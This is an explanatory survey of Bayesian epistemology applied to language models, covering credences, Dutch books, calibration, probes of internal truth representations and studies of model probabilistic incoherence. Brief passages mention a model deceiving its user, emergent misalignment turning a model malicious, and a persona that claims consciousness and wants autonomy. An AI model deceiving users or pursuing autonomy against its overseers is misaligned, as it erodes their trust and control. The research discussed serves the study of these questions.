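# Formal epistemology of AI: Bayesian accounts of machine belief, AI testimony and trust

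## What is a degree of belief, and what makes one rational?

Formal epistemology is the part of philosophy that uses probability theory and logic to work out what rational belief, evidence and trust are. It began with the study of human reasoners and scientific hypotheses. More recently, philosophers and computer scientists have applied its methods to AI systems, especially language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some ask whether such a system has degrees of belief at all, and whether these are consistent and accurate, while others ask how far a person should believe the system's answers. Both groups draw mainly on Bayesian epistemology, a tradition named after the eighteenth-century British cleric Thomas Bayes.

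Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether a new medicine interacts with grapefruit juice. She thinks it unlikely, but the chatbot answers "yes". She is now more confident that the two interact, though presumably not certain. How confident she ought to be depends on how likely she thought the interaction was beforehand and on how the chatbot's answers relate to the truth.

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, written as a number from 0 (certain that it is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). Saying only that someone believes or disbelieves a proposition leaves out how confident she is and how her confidence changes. Titelbaum, in *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief*, describes a physicist who believes that nuclear fusion is a viable energy source and also believes that her car will stop when she presses the brake. She stakes her life on the brakes every day but would not stake it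 on fusion. If she then reads about new difficulties in reactor design, she may still believe that fusion is viable, but less firmly.

Bayesians hold that rational credences obey the axioms of probability:

- No credence is below 0.
- A logical truth has credence 1.
- If two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each.

It follows that the credences in a claim and in its denial add up to 1. If the patient's credence in an interaction is 0.2, her credence that there is none must be 0.8. Credences that fit a single probability distribution are called coherent.

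### Updating on an answer

The axioms govern credences at one moment. To say how they should change, Bayesians use conditional probability, the probability of a hypothesis H on the supposition that E is true:

P(H given E) = P(H and E) / P(E), where P(E) is above 0.

Conditionalization is the rule that when a person learns E and nothing else, her new credence in H should equal her old credence in H given E. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* breaks the rule into two steps. The person sets her credence in every possibility that E rules out to 0, then scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1.

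Suppose the patient starts with a credence of 0.2, and that on questions of this kind the chatbot answers "yes" 90% of the time when the right answer is yes and 10% of the time when the right answer is no. Her credence is then divided among four possibilities.

| | Chatbot answers "yes" | Chatbot answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| The medicine interacts | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| It does not interact | 0.08 | 0.72 |

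When "yes" appears on the screen, the values in the right-hand column drop to 0. The remaining values add up to 0.26, of which 0.18 is for the interaction, so her new credence in the interaction is 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69.

Bayes' theorem gives the same result with less bookkeeping. In its simplest form it runs P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E). Writing the same line for the denial of H and dividing one by the other removes P(E) and leaves the odds form:

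odds of H after learning E = odds of H before × P(E given H) / P(E given not-H).

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Here it is 0.9 / 0.1, or 9. The patient's prior odds were 1 to 4, so her new odds are 9 to 4, which is a probability of 9/13, again about 0.69. Doctors use this ratio for diagnostic tests, where it is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Bayes' Theorem*, 2003).

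Her degree of belief ends up below 0.9, the figure many people expect when they overlook her starting point. She estimates that medicines that do not interact are four times as common as those that do, so even a small error rate among them produces a good number of false alarms. If she had started at 0.5, the same answer would have raised her degree of belief to 0.9, and if she had started at 0.02, to only about 0.16. A "no" would have had a ratio of 1/9 and lowered it from 0.2 to about 0.03. A chatbot that answered "yes" to everything would have a ratio of 1, so its "yes" should not change her degree of belief at all.

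The evidence she conditionalizes on is the chatbot's "yes", which she can read for herself, not the interaction itself, which she is trying to find out about. The calculation also assumes that she knows the two rates. Usually she does not, and *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) describes how one report must then change both her credence in the claim and her trust in the source. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent starting credences, including her 0.2, while objective Bayesians add further constraints, such as spreading credence evenly over the possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. Two people can therefore agree on the likelihood ratio and still end up with very different credences.

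### Why obey the axioms?

Philosophers have two standard arguments that credences ought to be coherent. The older one concerns betting and goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s. Someone might have a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial, which is 0.05 too much in total. She would then consider $75 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true, and $30 a fair price for one that pays $100 if it is false. If she buys both for $105, exactly one will pay, so she will lose $5 whether or not the claim is true. A Dutch book is a set of bets like this, each fair by the agent's own credences but together certain to lose her money. A bookmaker can construct one against any credences that break the probability axioms, but not (given some restrictions on the bets) against credences that obey them.

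The obvious objection to the Dutch book argument is that a person with incoherent degrees of belief can decline to bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits a more awkward objection to the philosopher Alan Hájek. If the bookmaker takes the other side of the same bets, the incoherent person is certain to win. Hájek calls the corresponding argument, which absurdly concludes that people ought to be incoherent, the Czech Book. He repairs the original argument by supposing that people accept favourable bets as well as fair ones, so that coherent bettors can also be sure of a gain. Even then, the argument's case against incoherence rests on losing money, and many epistemologists wanted a reason related to truth.

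The accuracy argument needs a measure of how far a credence lies from the truth. The usual choice is the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier 1950) addressed a dispute among meteorologists that had run for more than half a century over how to grade forecasts. The score counts a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0, then squares the difference between that number and the credence, so a lower score is better. For several propositions, one adds the squares or, as forecasters usually do, averages them.

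With credences of 0.75 and 0.30, the total penalty is 0.0625 + 0.09 = 0.1525 if the claim is true and 0.5625 + 0.49 = 1.0525 if it is false. Lowering each credence by 0.025 gives 0.725 and 0.275, which are coherent, and reduces the penalty to 0.15125 or 1.05125 respectively. The improvement is tiny, but it occurs whether the claim is true or false, so the person could have known without further evidence that her credences were less accurate than they could be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) sets out the general theorem that for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate in every possible state of the world, and that this is never true of a coherent set.

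The theorem requires a measure of accuracy that is continuous and strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define a scoring rule as proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probabilities she really holds, and as strictly proper if no other report does as well. The Brier score, which squares the gap between the reported probability and the outcome (1 or 0), is strictly proper. Someone with a credence of 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21 if she reports 0.7, 0.30 if she reports 1, and 0.25 if she reports 0.5. If the penalty were the gap itself, she would expect 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1. A forecaster scored that way learns to exaggerate, and presumably a machine would too.

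Both arguments set a standard that nobody meets. Credences would have to be exact to any number of decimal places, and every logical truth would need credence 1, including theorems that no one has yet proved. Defenders treat coherence as an ideal to approach and a useful starting point, like a frictionless surface in physics. People have beliefs even though they are incoherent, so incoherence alone doesn't show that an AI system has no beliefs.

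### Calibration, belief and knowledge

Coherence concerns only how credences fit one another, so someone can be perfectly coherent while being wrong about nearly everything. Calibration compares credences with the facts. A person is well calibrated if about 80% of the claims she believes with 80% confidence are true, and likewise at every other level of confidence.

Forecasts can be perfectly calibrated and still be uninformative. Suppose that half of a long list of yes-or-no questions have the answer yes. A forecaster who gives yes a probability of 0.5 on every question is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which answers are yes. Her average Brier score is 0.25. A second forecaster gives 0.9 to the answer she favours and is right nine times in ten. She is equally well calibrated, but her average score is 0.09. Lower is better, and hers is lower because the Brier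 score also rewards telling true claims from false ones.

People also need to be able to say that they simply believe something. Many philosophers hold that to believe something outright is to have a credence in it above some threshold, an idea they trace to John Locke. The threshold depends on what is at stake. If a true belief has a value of R and a false one has a value of −W, believing is better than suspending judgement when one's credence exceeds W / (R + W). The patient, whose credence is 0.69, may believe the chatbot if being wrong is twice as bad as being right is good, since the threshold is then about 0.67. If being wrong is three times as bad, the threshold rises to 0.75 and she should suspend judgement.

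If belief is credence above a threshold, a person can have inconsistent beliefs even when her credences are coherent. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, her credence that any given ticket will lose is very high, so she believes of each ticket that it will lose. Yet she also believes that one of them will win. Some philosophers conclude that beliefs need not all be consistent, and others that high credence is not enough for belief. The question remains open.

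Knowledge requires more than belief or a high credence. The traditional analysis defines it as justified true belief, so no one can know a falsehood, however high their credence in it. Most philosophers now think these three conditions are not sufficient, because a justified belief can be true by luck.

### What a language model is

A language model is a mathematical function that takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or punctuation marks) and outputs, for every token in its vocabulary, an estimate of the probability that it comes next. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, give the example of the question "Who directed Fight Club?" A program runs the model on the question and picks a token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. If it picks "David", it adds "David" to the text and runs the model again, and this time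 it might pick "Fincher".

The probabilities come from training. A large model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers feed it vast amounts of text and, wherever it gave the actual next token a low probability, adjust the numbers slightly to raise that probability. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, which is a strictly proper score. So this first stage of training favours accurate probabilities, but only about which token comes next in a text.

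A network trained only in this way continues documents, so it may well follow a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further on examples of good answers and reward it for answers that human raters or automatic checks approve. The system still draws one token at a time from a distribution, but the probabilities now reflect what earned reward as well as what people tend to write.

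Researchers get a "confidence" from a language model in three ways. They can use token probability, giving the model a prompt such as "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and looking up the probability it assigns to "True". They can use repeated sampling, asking "Who directed Fight Club?" a hundred times and counting the answers. If the model answers "David Fincher" 95 times, its confidence in that answer is about 95%. Or they can ask the model how confident it is and use the number it states.

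The three measures sometimes disagree. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, applied all three to two OpenAI models of 2024, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. In one test, they gave the models passages that reached the right answer by guesswork or faulty reasoning. Confidence rose slightly when measured by token probability or by sampling, but the confidence the models stated in words did not change significantly. Anyone reporting a language model's confidence therefore has to specify which measure they used.

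Suppose the patient's chatbot answers "yes" and adds that it is 97% sure. We can ask whether 0.97 is in any sense the machine's credence, whether it coheres with the system's other numbers, whether it changes properly with new evidence, and whether answers given at 97% are right 97% of the time. How confident the patient should be is a separate question, and she need not copy the figure. For her, "yes, 97%" is one more piece of evidence, and its weight depends on how much more often the chatbot produces those words when the medicine interacts than when it does not. If the chatbot attaches 97% to every answer, right or wrong, the figure adds nothing to the "yes" and her credence stays at 0.69. She can make this calculation even if the machine has no beliefs, just as she can treat a thermometer reading as evidence.

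## Do language models have degrees of belief?

Researchers often write that a language model is "75% confident" of something. Keeling and Street asked what such statements mean and whether any are true. They concluded that researchers mean them literally and that models may well have credences, though the evidence is inconclusive. They also concluded that the usual measurements might not track those credences even if they exist.

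Keeling and Street argue for reading statements about a model's confidence literally. They note that researchers support these statements with experiments, as people do when they think there is a fact to find out. They then rule out two other readings. Confidence about who directed *Fight Club* concerns the film rather than which token follows which, so these statements can't be shorthand for next-token probabilities. Researchers also mean more than that they can get a useful number out of the program. Many want models to be honest, and they warn that a model could be well calibrated just by imitating a well-calibrated person. This warning would make little sense unless they thought the model had some real confidence that its words could misreport.

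The weakest step in Keeling and Street's argument is their dismissal of the view, common in economics, that credences are the numbers that make best sense of an agent's choices. They dismiss it partly because researchers were citing models' stated confidence and answer counts as evidence, rather than models' choices. That was a fair description in 2024, but some researchers now infer a model's beliefs from its choices.

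The case for thinking that language models have credences, or degrees of confidence, is that credences would explain what the models can do. A model can navigate a simulated space by typing commands such as "move left" and then describe the layout, perhaps because it has degrees of confidence about where things are. But it might instead be exploiting statistical patterns in language, and Keeling and Street think it is a stretch to call credences the best explanation. They do not count a model's own statements of confidence as evidence, because developers train models to reproduce the way people talk.

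They take experiments with probes more seriously. Probes are small separate programs that researchers train to tell from a model's internal activations (the numbers passing through its network) whether a sentence is true. Probes do better than chance, so the activations carry information about truth, but that information need not amount to belief. A probe could also succeed if the model had desires that happened to be stronger for true propositions. Even a belief-like marker for "true" might not come in degrees.

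### Trouble with the measurements

Counting a model's answers to a repeated question looks objective, but the counts depend on a setting called temperature. The network gives each possible token k a score x_k, and the program converts the scores into probabilities with the formula

p_k = exp(x_k / T) / Σ exp(x_i / T),

where T is the temperature. Suppose that "yes" and "no" are the only possible answers and that "yes" has a probability of 0.8 when T is 1. At T = 0.5 its probability is 0.94, and at T = 2 it is 0.67. The network is the same throughout, so at most one of these numbers can be its credence. The natural choice is the temperature that developers used in training, typically 1, with no further limit on which tokens the program may draw. Keeling and Street accept that this removes the distortion, but they still see no positive reason to think that the resulting frequencies match a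 credence.

Token probabilities apply to words, whereas credences apply to propositions, so we need a rule for deriving a model's credences from its token probabilities. Suppose a model, asked whether Fincher directed *Fight Club*, gives 0.50 to "Yes", 0.10 to "Sure", 0.20 to "No", 0.12 to "Probably" and 0.08 to irrelevant words. Its credence might be 0.50 (the probability of "Yes"), 0.60 (adding "Sure") or 0.75 (dividing 0.60 by 0.80, the total probability of "Yes", "Sure" and "No"). None of these uses "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the claim, and there is no obvious way to combine a 12% chance of "Probably" with a 60% chance of a plain yes. Rewording the question as "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" can change all of these numbers.

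Keeling and Street's objection to using stated confidence as a measure of credence is less convincing. They argue that because a language model samples its words at random, it may report a different figure each time, so no single report can directly indicate a credence. But bathroom scales are still useful if their readings vary by a pound. Experiments are needed to find out how much a model's stated figures vary and whether they predict anything else it does.

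### Looking for beliefs inside the network

To find out which of two events a person thinks more likely, a researcher can let her choose between a dollar if the first happens and a dollar if the second does. The researcher can also pay her for forecasts according to a strictly proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that neither method works on a language model, which can't collect the money and might not care about it if it could. However, researchers can read every number inside the network, change one and run it again, and start each trial with no memory of the last, which psychologists can't do with a person.

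Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for an internal representation of truth, meaning a way the network tags a sentence as true or false (or as more or less likely) and uses the tag to work out what to write. Sceptics reply that a system built to predict the next token can't have such a representation. Herrmann and Levinstein think this confuses the goal of training with the means of reaching it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans still came to track the truth about many things.

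They set four conditions for calling a representation belief-like, all of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: on questions where the model ought to know the answer, the beliefs that researchers decode are mostly true or, if they are credences, score well under a strictly proper score.
- Coherence: the decoded beliefs roughly obey logic or the probability axioms, and rewording a sentence without changing its meaning doesn't change them.
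- Uniformity: the same decoding method works across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, when it produces its output.

A representation can do well on one condition and badly on another. In 2023 the computer scientists Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built probes that seemed to read a model's beliefs. The probes were over 80% accurate on a set of common facts, but the set contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, about chance, even though the probes had trained on other negated sentences. The probes therefore met the accuracy condition on the original sentences but did badly on coherence. Presumably they had picked up some property that correlates with truth in simple affirmative sentences.

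To test whether a model uses a supposed marker for "true", researchers can alter the activations so that it becomes the marker for "false". If the model then starts calling true sentences false, it was probably relying on that marker. Such tests are harder to design for belief than for grammar, because what a model does with a belief depends on what else it is doing. Even a model trying to deceive its user, for example, would do better with more true beliefs.

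Uniformity looks difficult to satisfy. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues looked in Google's Gemma 3 for a "factuality" direction, a weighted sum of activations that is high for correct answers to yes-or-no questions and low for incorrect ones. They fitted it to keep working after a user announced "opposite day" and asked for wrong answers. Then they gave the model a prewritten conversation about whether it was conscious, and another in which a chatbot discusses chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The direction still separated correct from incorrect answers to basic science questions, but it reversed on questions about the conversation's topic, so that incorrect answers scored as factual.

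The model's beliefs about chakras may have changed, or the direction may have stopped measuring belief. We can't tell which from the activations alone. Either way, the direction would mislead someone who used it to check whether the model's answers were true.

### Belief as whatever predicts behaviour

Herrmann and Levinstein examine a language model's internals because they doubt that its behaviour alone will reveal stable beliefs. Interpretationists think behaviour is enough. On their view, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if one can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. As Goldstein and Levinstein explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), its desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to promote them. For example, someone who takes an umbrella to work wants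 to stay dry and believes that it may rain.

Interpretationism sets a low standard for belief. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) stress that it allows very simple creatures to have beliefs, and that it differs sharply from views on which belief requires consciousness or intelligence. Representationalists set a higher standard, requiring an inner state that carries the content of the belief and plays the right part in producing behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions are meant to identify this kind of state.

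Many people object that a language model only imitates people who have beliefs. An actor playing a surgeon can talk convincingly about sutures without believing that she is about to operate. Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, develop this objection in the interpretationist's own terms. Roberta and Callum are playing Dungeons and Dragons as a queen and a bard. Callum can predict what happens next by asking what the queen wants. But he can predict it equally well by asking what Roberta wants and how she thinks the queen would act, and this also works when someone stops playing to argue about the rules. Callum can therefore predict everything by assuming two minds that he could by assuming four, so the queen and the bard have no minds of their own. If the assistant in a chat window is a character in the same sense, it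 has no beliefs either.

Keeling and Street reply that the chatbot has no counterpart to Roberta. Several copies of a model, or several different models, may produce one character's lines, and outside the chat format a trained model often produces text that makes no psychological sense. The character is therefore the simplest thing to which one can attribute beliefs. Users can also test their claims about it. If two users disagree about whether a chatbot will refuse a request, they can make the request and see. This makes the character more than a user's projection like Wilson, the volleyball that a castaway befriends in the film *Cast Away*, because two castaways who separately guessed at Wilson's opinions would have nothing to check their guesses against.

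The reply depends on the underlying network having no unified psychology, and Keeling and Street describe the evidence for that as early. It also depends on interpretationism, which they assume without defending. Still, it shows that "it's only imitating" is an incomplete objection. Roberta can imitate a queen without sharing the queen's beliefs because she has other beliefs that better explain her performance. Anyone who makes the same claim about a chatbot needs to say what its other beliefs are.

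### One number behind sixteen answers

If interpretationists are right, one can test whether models have degrees of belief by trying to predict what they do. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ran such a test on nine models, with 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, the model read a real patient's profile from a US health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which most players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a named player was one. In the third, it read about two versions of a social science survey experiment and judged whether the first version would produce the higher average result.

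Smolin and Wilder gave each model 16 prompts about every case. In three, they asked how likely the claim was, with the answer to be given as a number, as one of five ranges, or on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". In one, they asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. In the other twelve, they asked for a decision on stated terms, using three equivalent wordings at each of four probability thresholds. For the 20% threshold, they told the model in one prompt to screen if the probability of disease was at least 20%, and in another that missing a case was four times as bad as screening a healthy patient. In the third, they offered a bet that would win 4 points if the patient had the disease and lose 1 point if not. Anyone maximising expected value should say yes to all three when her credence that the patient has the disease is above 1 / (4 + 1), or 0.2.

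They then asked whether a single number for each case, z, could account for all 16 answers. Without restrictions, success would mean nothing, because one number can encode any behaviour at all. Thirteen yes-or-no decisions could simply be the first thirteen binary digits of z. So Smolin and Wilder required a higher z always to make "yes" more likely. For decision j the formula is

log-odds of "yes" = α_j + β_j × (log-odds of z), with β_j above 0.

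α_j and β_j are the same for every case in a domain, so they can't be tuned to a particular patient. They determine where the model switches from no to yes and how sharply. For example, if the switch comes at z = 0.2 and β_j is 2, the chance of "yes" is 16% at z = 0.1, 50% at z = 0.2 and 94% at z = 0.5. Smolin and Wilder also required the model's numerical probability reports to average to z, which puts z on the probability scale. And they assumed that the 16 answers are independent given z, so z has to account for any correlation among them.

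Smolin and Wilder fitted the formulas on some cases and tested them on others. For each new case, they worked out z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, and then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions had a concordance (the share of pairs of cases put in the right order) of about 0.8 to 0.95, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variance in the answers. Weaker models scored much lower on both measures. Adding a second hidden number made no detectable difference, and neither did replacing the formula with a more flexible curve.

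They also predicted decisions in a wording, or a whole domain, that they had left out of the fitting. The predictions stayed highly accurate for the strongest models but got noticeably worse for the weaker ones. Weaker models were also more sensitive to wording. They often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in other words. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest models.

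The experiment also bears on Keeling and Street's doubts about stated confidence. For the best models, the answer to the one prompt that asked for a numerical probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance that Smolin and Wilder got from using all the other available answers. A model's stated probability may be unstable, but in a strong model it is still a good guide to the model's later behavior.

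For an interpretationist, this is strong evidence that the most capable models have degrees of belief about kidney disease, werewolves and survey experiments. But it covers only one-off decisions, and it doesn't test the probability axioms, since no prompt included both a claim and its denial, or a combination of claims. Other researchers have found that models' probabilities often break the axioms. It's also unclear how much passing the test shows, since a simple kidney-risk calculator with an adjustable threshold would presumably do very well in the medical domain. An interpretationist can accept that the calculator has a very thin sort of belief, or can argue that the strong models differ because they handled a range of subjects and wordings that a calculator could not.

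A representationalist can accept all these results and still deny that the models have beliefs, as Smolin and Wilder acknowledge. They inferred z from the models' outputs and did not look for it in the network. Their prompts also told the models to reason in writing before answering, so a model might write out a new estimate of the patient's risk each time and compare it with the threshold. Its answers would then be consistent because it makes similar estimates from the same profile, even if nothing inside it represents the patient as likely to be ill. Repeating the experiment without written reasoning, and probing the activations for something that matches z, would help to settle whether the models have such a representation.

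### Who holds the belief?

If language models have beliefs, it isn't obvious what exactly holds them. A popular model takes part in many conversations at once and may seem to hold different opinions in different ones. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, attributes "quasi-beliefs" to a virtual entity tied to a single conversation, rather than to the trained model in the abstract or to the hardware. Hardware is a poor candidate because different servers may produce successive replies in one conversation, and a single chip works on many conversations at once, as Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?*.

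The philosopher Jonathan Birch draws a more sceptical conclusion from the same facts. He argues that if only the written transcript connects one reply to the next, the lasting partner in the conversation is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin answer that more than the transcript carries over. As a model writes, it stores internal results for each token and uses them for later ones. In one experiment, researchers asked Anthropic's model Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it" and found that it had activated a representation of "rabbit" before writing the first word of the line. When a conversation moves to a new server running the same model, that server rebuilds nearly identical internal states from the transcript. A different model would build different states, so Beckmann and Butlin think that switching models mid-conversation probably brings in a new mind, whereas Chalmers would say the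 same mind continues.

Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's credence depends on the particular run. Five times per case, they asked two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, to reason in writing about how likely a claim was, without asking for a number. They then continued each piece of reasoning in five independent runs and asked for a probability in each, which gave 750 answers per model for a domain of 30 cases. The shared reasoning typically explained about half of the variation among answers to the same case. If the trained model alone fixed the credence, answers that continued the same reasoning would be no more alike than answers that continued different reasoning.

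In a second version, they inferred z from the answers that followed one piece of reasoning and used it to predict the answers that followed another. The predictions usually kept some of their accuracy, so separate runs of a model have a good deal in common. But predictions from the same piece of reasoning were generally better, sometimes much better. So it makes sense to speak of both what a model tends to believe about a case and what it has come to believe in one conversation. If the patient with the grapefruit juice opens a new chat and asks again, the chatbot may reason its way to a somewhat different credence.

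Beckmann and Butlin add personas to the list of candidates. A persona is a stable character with its own values and traits, such as the helpful assistant that developers train a model to be. If a long conversation turns the assistant into a character that insists it is conscious and wants autonomy, they think it is reasonable, though not compulsory, to say that one mind has replaced another. One difficulty with saying this is that the new character has access to everything the old one worked out in the conversation, much as a person keeps her memories after a change of personality.

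Whether a persona has beliefs depends partly on how deeply adopting it changes the model. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that models playing historical figures gave answers to match, but their internal representations of truth stayed largely the same. These representations changed more under emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model malicious in general. So a chatbot playing Charles Darwin probably doesn't share Darwin's beliefs, but a model that has turned malicious may have changed some of its own. The reversals that Lampinen and colleagues found don't fit this pattern well, because a conversation produced them without any retraining. They affected only the topic under discussion, which may partly explain the difference.

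## Are a language model's probabilities consistent with one another?

Smolin and Wilder's experiment left open whether a model's probabilities obey the axioms of probability, and often they don't. A model may say in one chat that an event has a 60% chance of happening, and in another that it has a 50% chance of not happening. Researchers measure how serious such errors are by calculating how much money someone could make by betting against the model.

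### From incoherence to a sure loss

The theorem behind the Dutch book argument comes from a 1937 paper by Bruno de Finetti. It applies to any finite list of events whose logical relations we know. Credences assigned to those events fit some probability distribution if and only if there is no Dutch book against them.

If credences are coherent, no combination of bets at the matching prices can make money in every possible outcome. Coherent credences fit a probability distribution, and under that distribution each bet has an expected profit of zero, so any combination of the bets does too. A combination that made money in every outcome would have an expected profit above zero.

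The reason incoherent credences always lose is geometric. We can treat a set of credences as a point, with one coordinate for each event. Each possible outcome is also a point, with a 1 for every event that occurs and a 0 for every one that doesn't. Coherent credences are weighted averages of these outcome points, so they fill a shape with the outcomes at its corners. For a claim and its denial, the corners are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the shape is the line segment between them.

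Incoherent credences form a point outside the shape, and a flat sheet always fits between that point and the shape. An arrow perpendicular to the sheet and pointing towards the shape gives the bookmaker's stakes, with a negative coordinate meaning a bet against that event. Every outcome lies further along the arrow's direction than the credences do, so the bookmaker profits whatever happens. With credences of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial, the arrow points down and to the left, and the bookmaker bets equally against both.

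The theorem covers only credences held at one time. Bets that exploit a bad way of revising credences need a separate argument.

### How large is the loss?

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure incoherence by the size of the best Dutch book. Let p_i be the model's probability for event i, let M_ij be 1 if event i occurs in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't, and let b_i be the stake on event i (negative for a bet against it). Then

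arbitrage profit = max over b of [min over j of Σ_i b_i × (M_ij − p_i)], where Σ_i |b_i| ≤ 1.

For each way of dividing a total stake of 1 among the events, one finds the worst-case profit, then picks the division with the highest. The stake is the face value of the tickets, not their price. Without a cap on the total stake, anyone with a Dutch book could keep doubling the bets and the profit.

The same number has a second reading that doesn't mention money:

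arbitrage profit = min over coherent forecasts q of [max over i of |q_i − p_i|].

The bettor's largest guaranteed profit per unit staked equals the smallest ε such that moving each probability by at most ε can make the whole set coherent. A coherent forecast is an average of outcomes, so the bettor's lowest profit across outcomes equals the lowest expected profit across coherent forecasts. By the minimax theorem, the result is the same if the coherent forecast q is chosen first and the bettor responds to it. The best response is to put the whole stake on the event where q differs most from the model's probabilities p, which gives an expected profit equal to that difference.

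In one of Andrews and Sarkar's examples, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that a stock would fall by up to one standard deviation the next day, and 0.3833 that it would rise by less than that. It gave 0.8167 for the two ranges combined, although the separate probabilities add up to 0.7833. A bettor can buy a third of a ticket on each part for 0.2611 in total and sell a third of a ticket on the combined range for 0.2722. If the return lands in the combined range, one of the two purchases pays what the bettor owes on the sale. If it lands elsewhere, nobody owes anything. Either way, the bettor keeps about 0.0111. Raising the first two probabilities by that amount and lowering the third by the same amount would make the three consistent.

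### Fifteen models and the stock market

Andrews and Sarkar's main experiment used 100 stock-days, each a single stock on a single date between August and December 2025. They gave the model the stock's last 60 daily returns without naming the company. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible. In the basic version, they asked about each event in a separate session, as if the questions came from different users. Across all variations, they collected 365,100 answers from 15 models.

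The average arbitrage profit ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. This means that some probabilities in a typical set of answers from the Mistral model had to move by about 20 percentage points to become consistent. Rounding could account for at most 0.00005 of the profit. Average Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, presumably because nobody can predict daily stock returns very well.

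Andrews and Sarkar ran their follow-up experiments on GPT-OSS-120B, which had looked unusually coherent in early trials. It gave identical answers in all five repetitions 95% of the time, and averaging the repetitions helped only a little, so its errors were not mainly random. Incoherence rose sharply, in the worst cases by about a factor of ten, when the user added that "my gut says the probability is around 70%" or expressed optimism about the stock. A remark that the user's phone battery was at 70% also increased it. If a model's answers shift towards 70% whatever the question, they will do so for both an event and its opposite, which can't both be 70% likely.

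Questions about two stocks or several days also produced more incoherence. Some of this increase is automatic, because adding events can never lower the arbitrage profit. So Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how tightly the questions were logically linked. The more tightly linked sets had higher profits, by 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days, which is substantial for a model whose basic score was 0.002.

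Earlier researchers had tested one rule at a time. Zhu and Griffiths reported in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) that models broke the rules of probability in ways that resembled human errors. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues then built ten checks for forecasts of real events. One requires the probabilities of a claim and its denial to sum to 1. Another requires the probability of P, times the probability of Q given P, to equal the probability of P and Q together. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed the denial check on 58% of pairs based on prediction-market questions. Paleka and colleagues counted a pair as a failure if it was at least as inconsistent as assigning 0.5 to a claim and 0.6 to its denial.

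Paleka and colleagues' measure also used betting profits, but against a market maker whose prices are more sensitive near 0 and 1. If two probabilities should add up to 1, the pair 0.89 and 0.01 is off by 0.1, as is the pair 0.5 and 0.6. Andrews and Sarkar's measure gives both pairs a score of 0.05, while Paleka and colleagues' measure rates the first as more than five times worse. This seems right for rare disasters, where the difference between 1% and 11% matters a great deal. However, Andrews and Sarkar's approach has the advantage of covering every constraint on a set of events at once, including any that nobody thought to check.

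Newer models rarely make some textbook mistakes. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports that in at most 10% of cases, five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, rated two events happening together as more likely than one of those events. But when a probability should have only risen or only fallen as some quantity increased, it moved the wrong way 28% to 33% of the time.

### Coherent and wrong

Someone who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is coherent. Nobody can make a Dutch book against this forecaster, but anyone can win money by betting against the forecast and waiting a day. Coherence rules out only combinations of credences that are wrong in every possible world, while accuracy depends on which world is actual.

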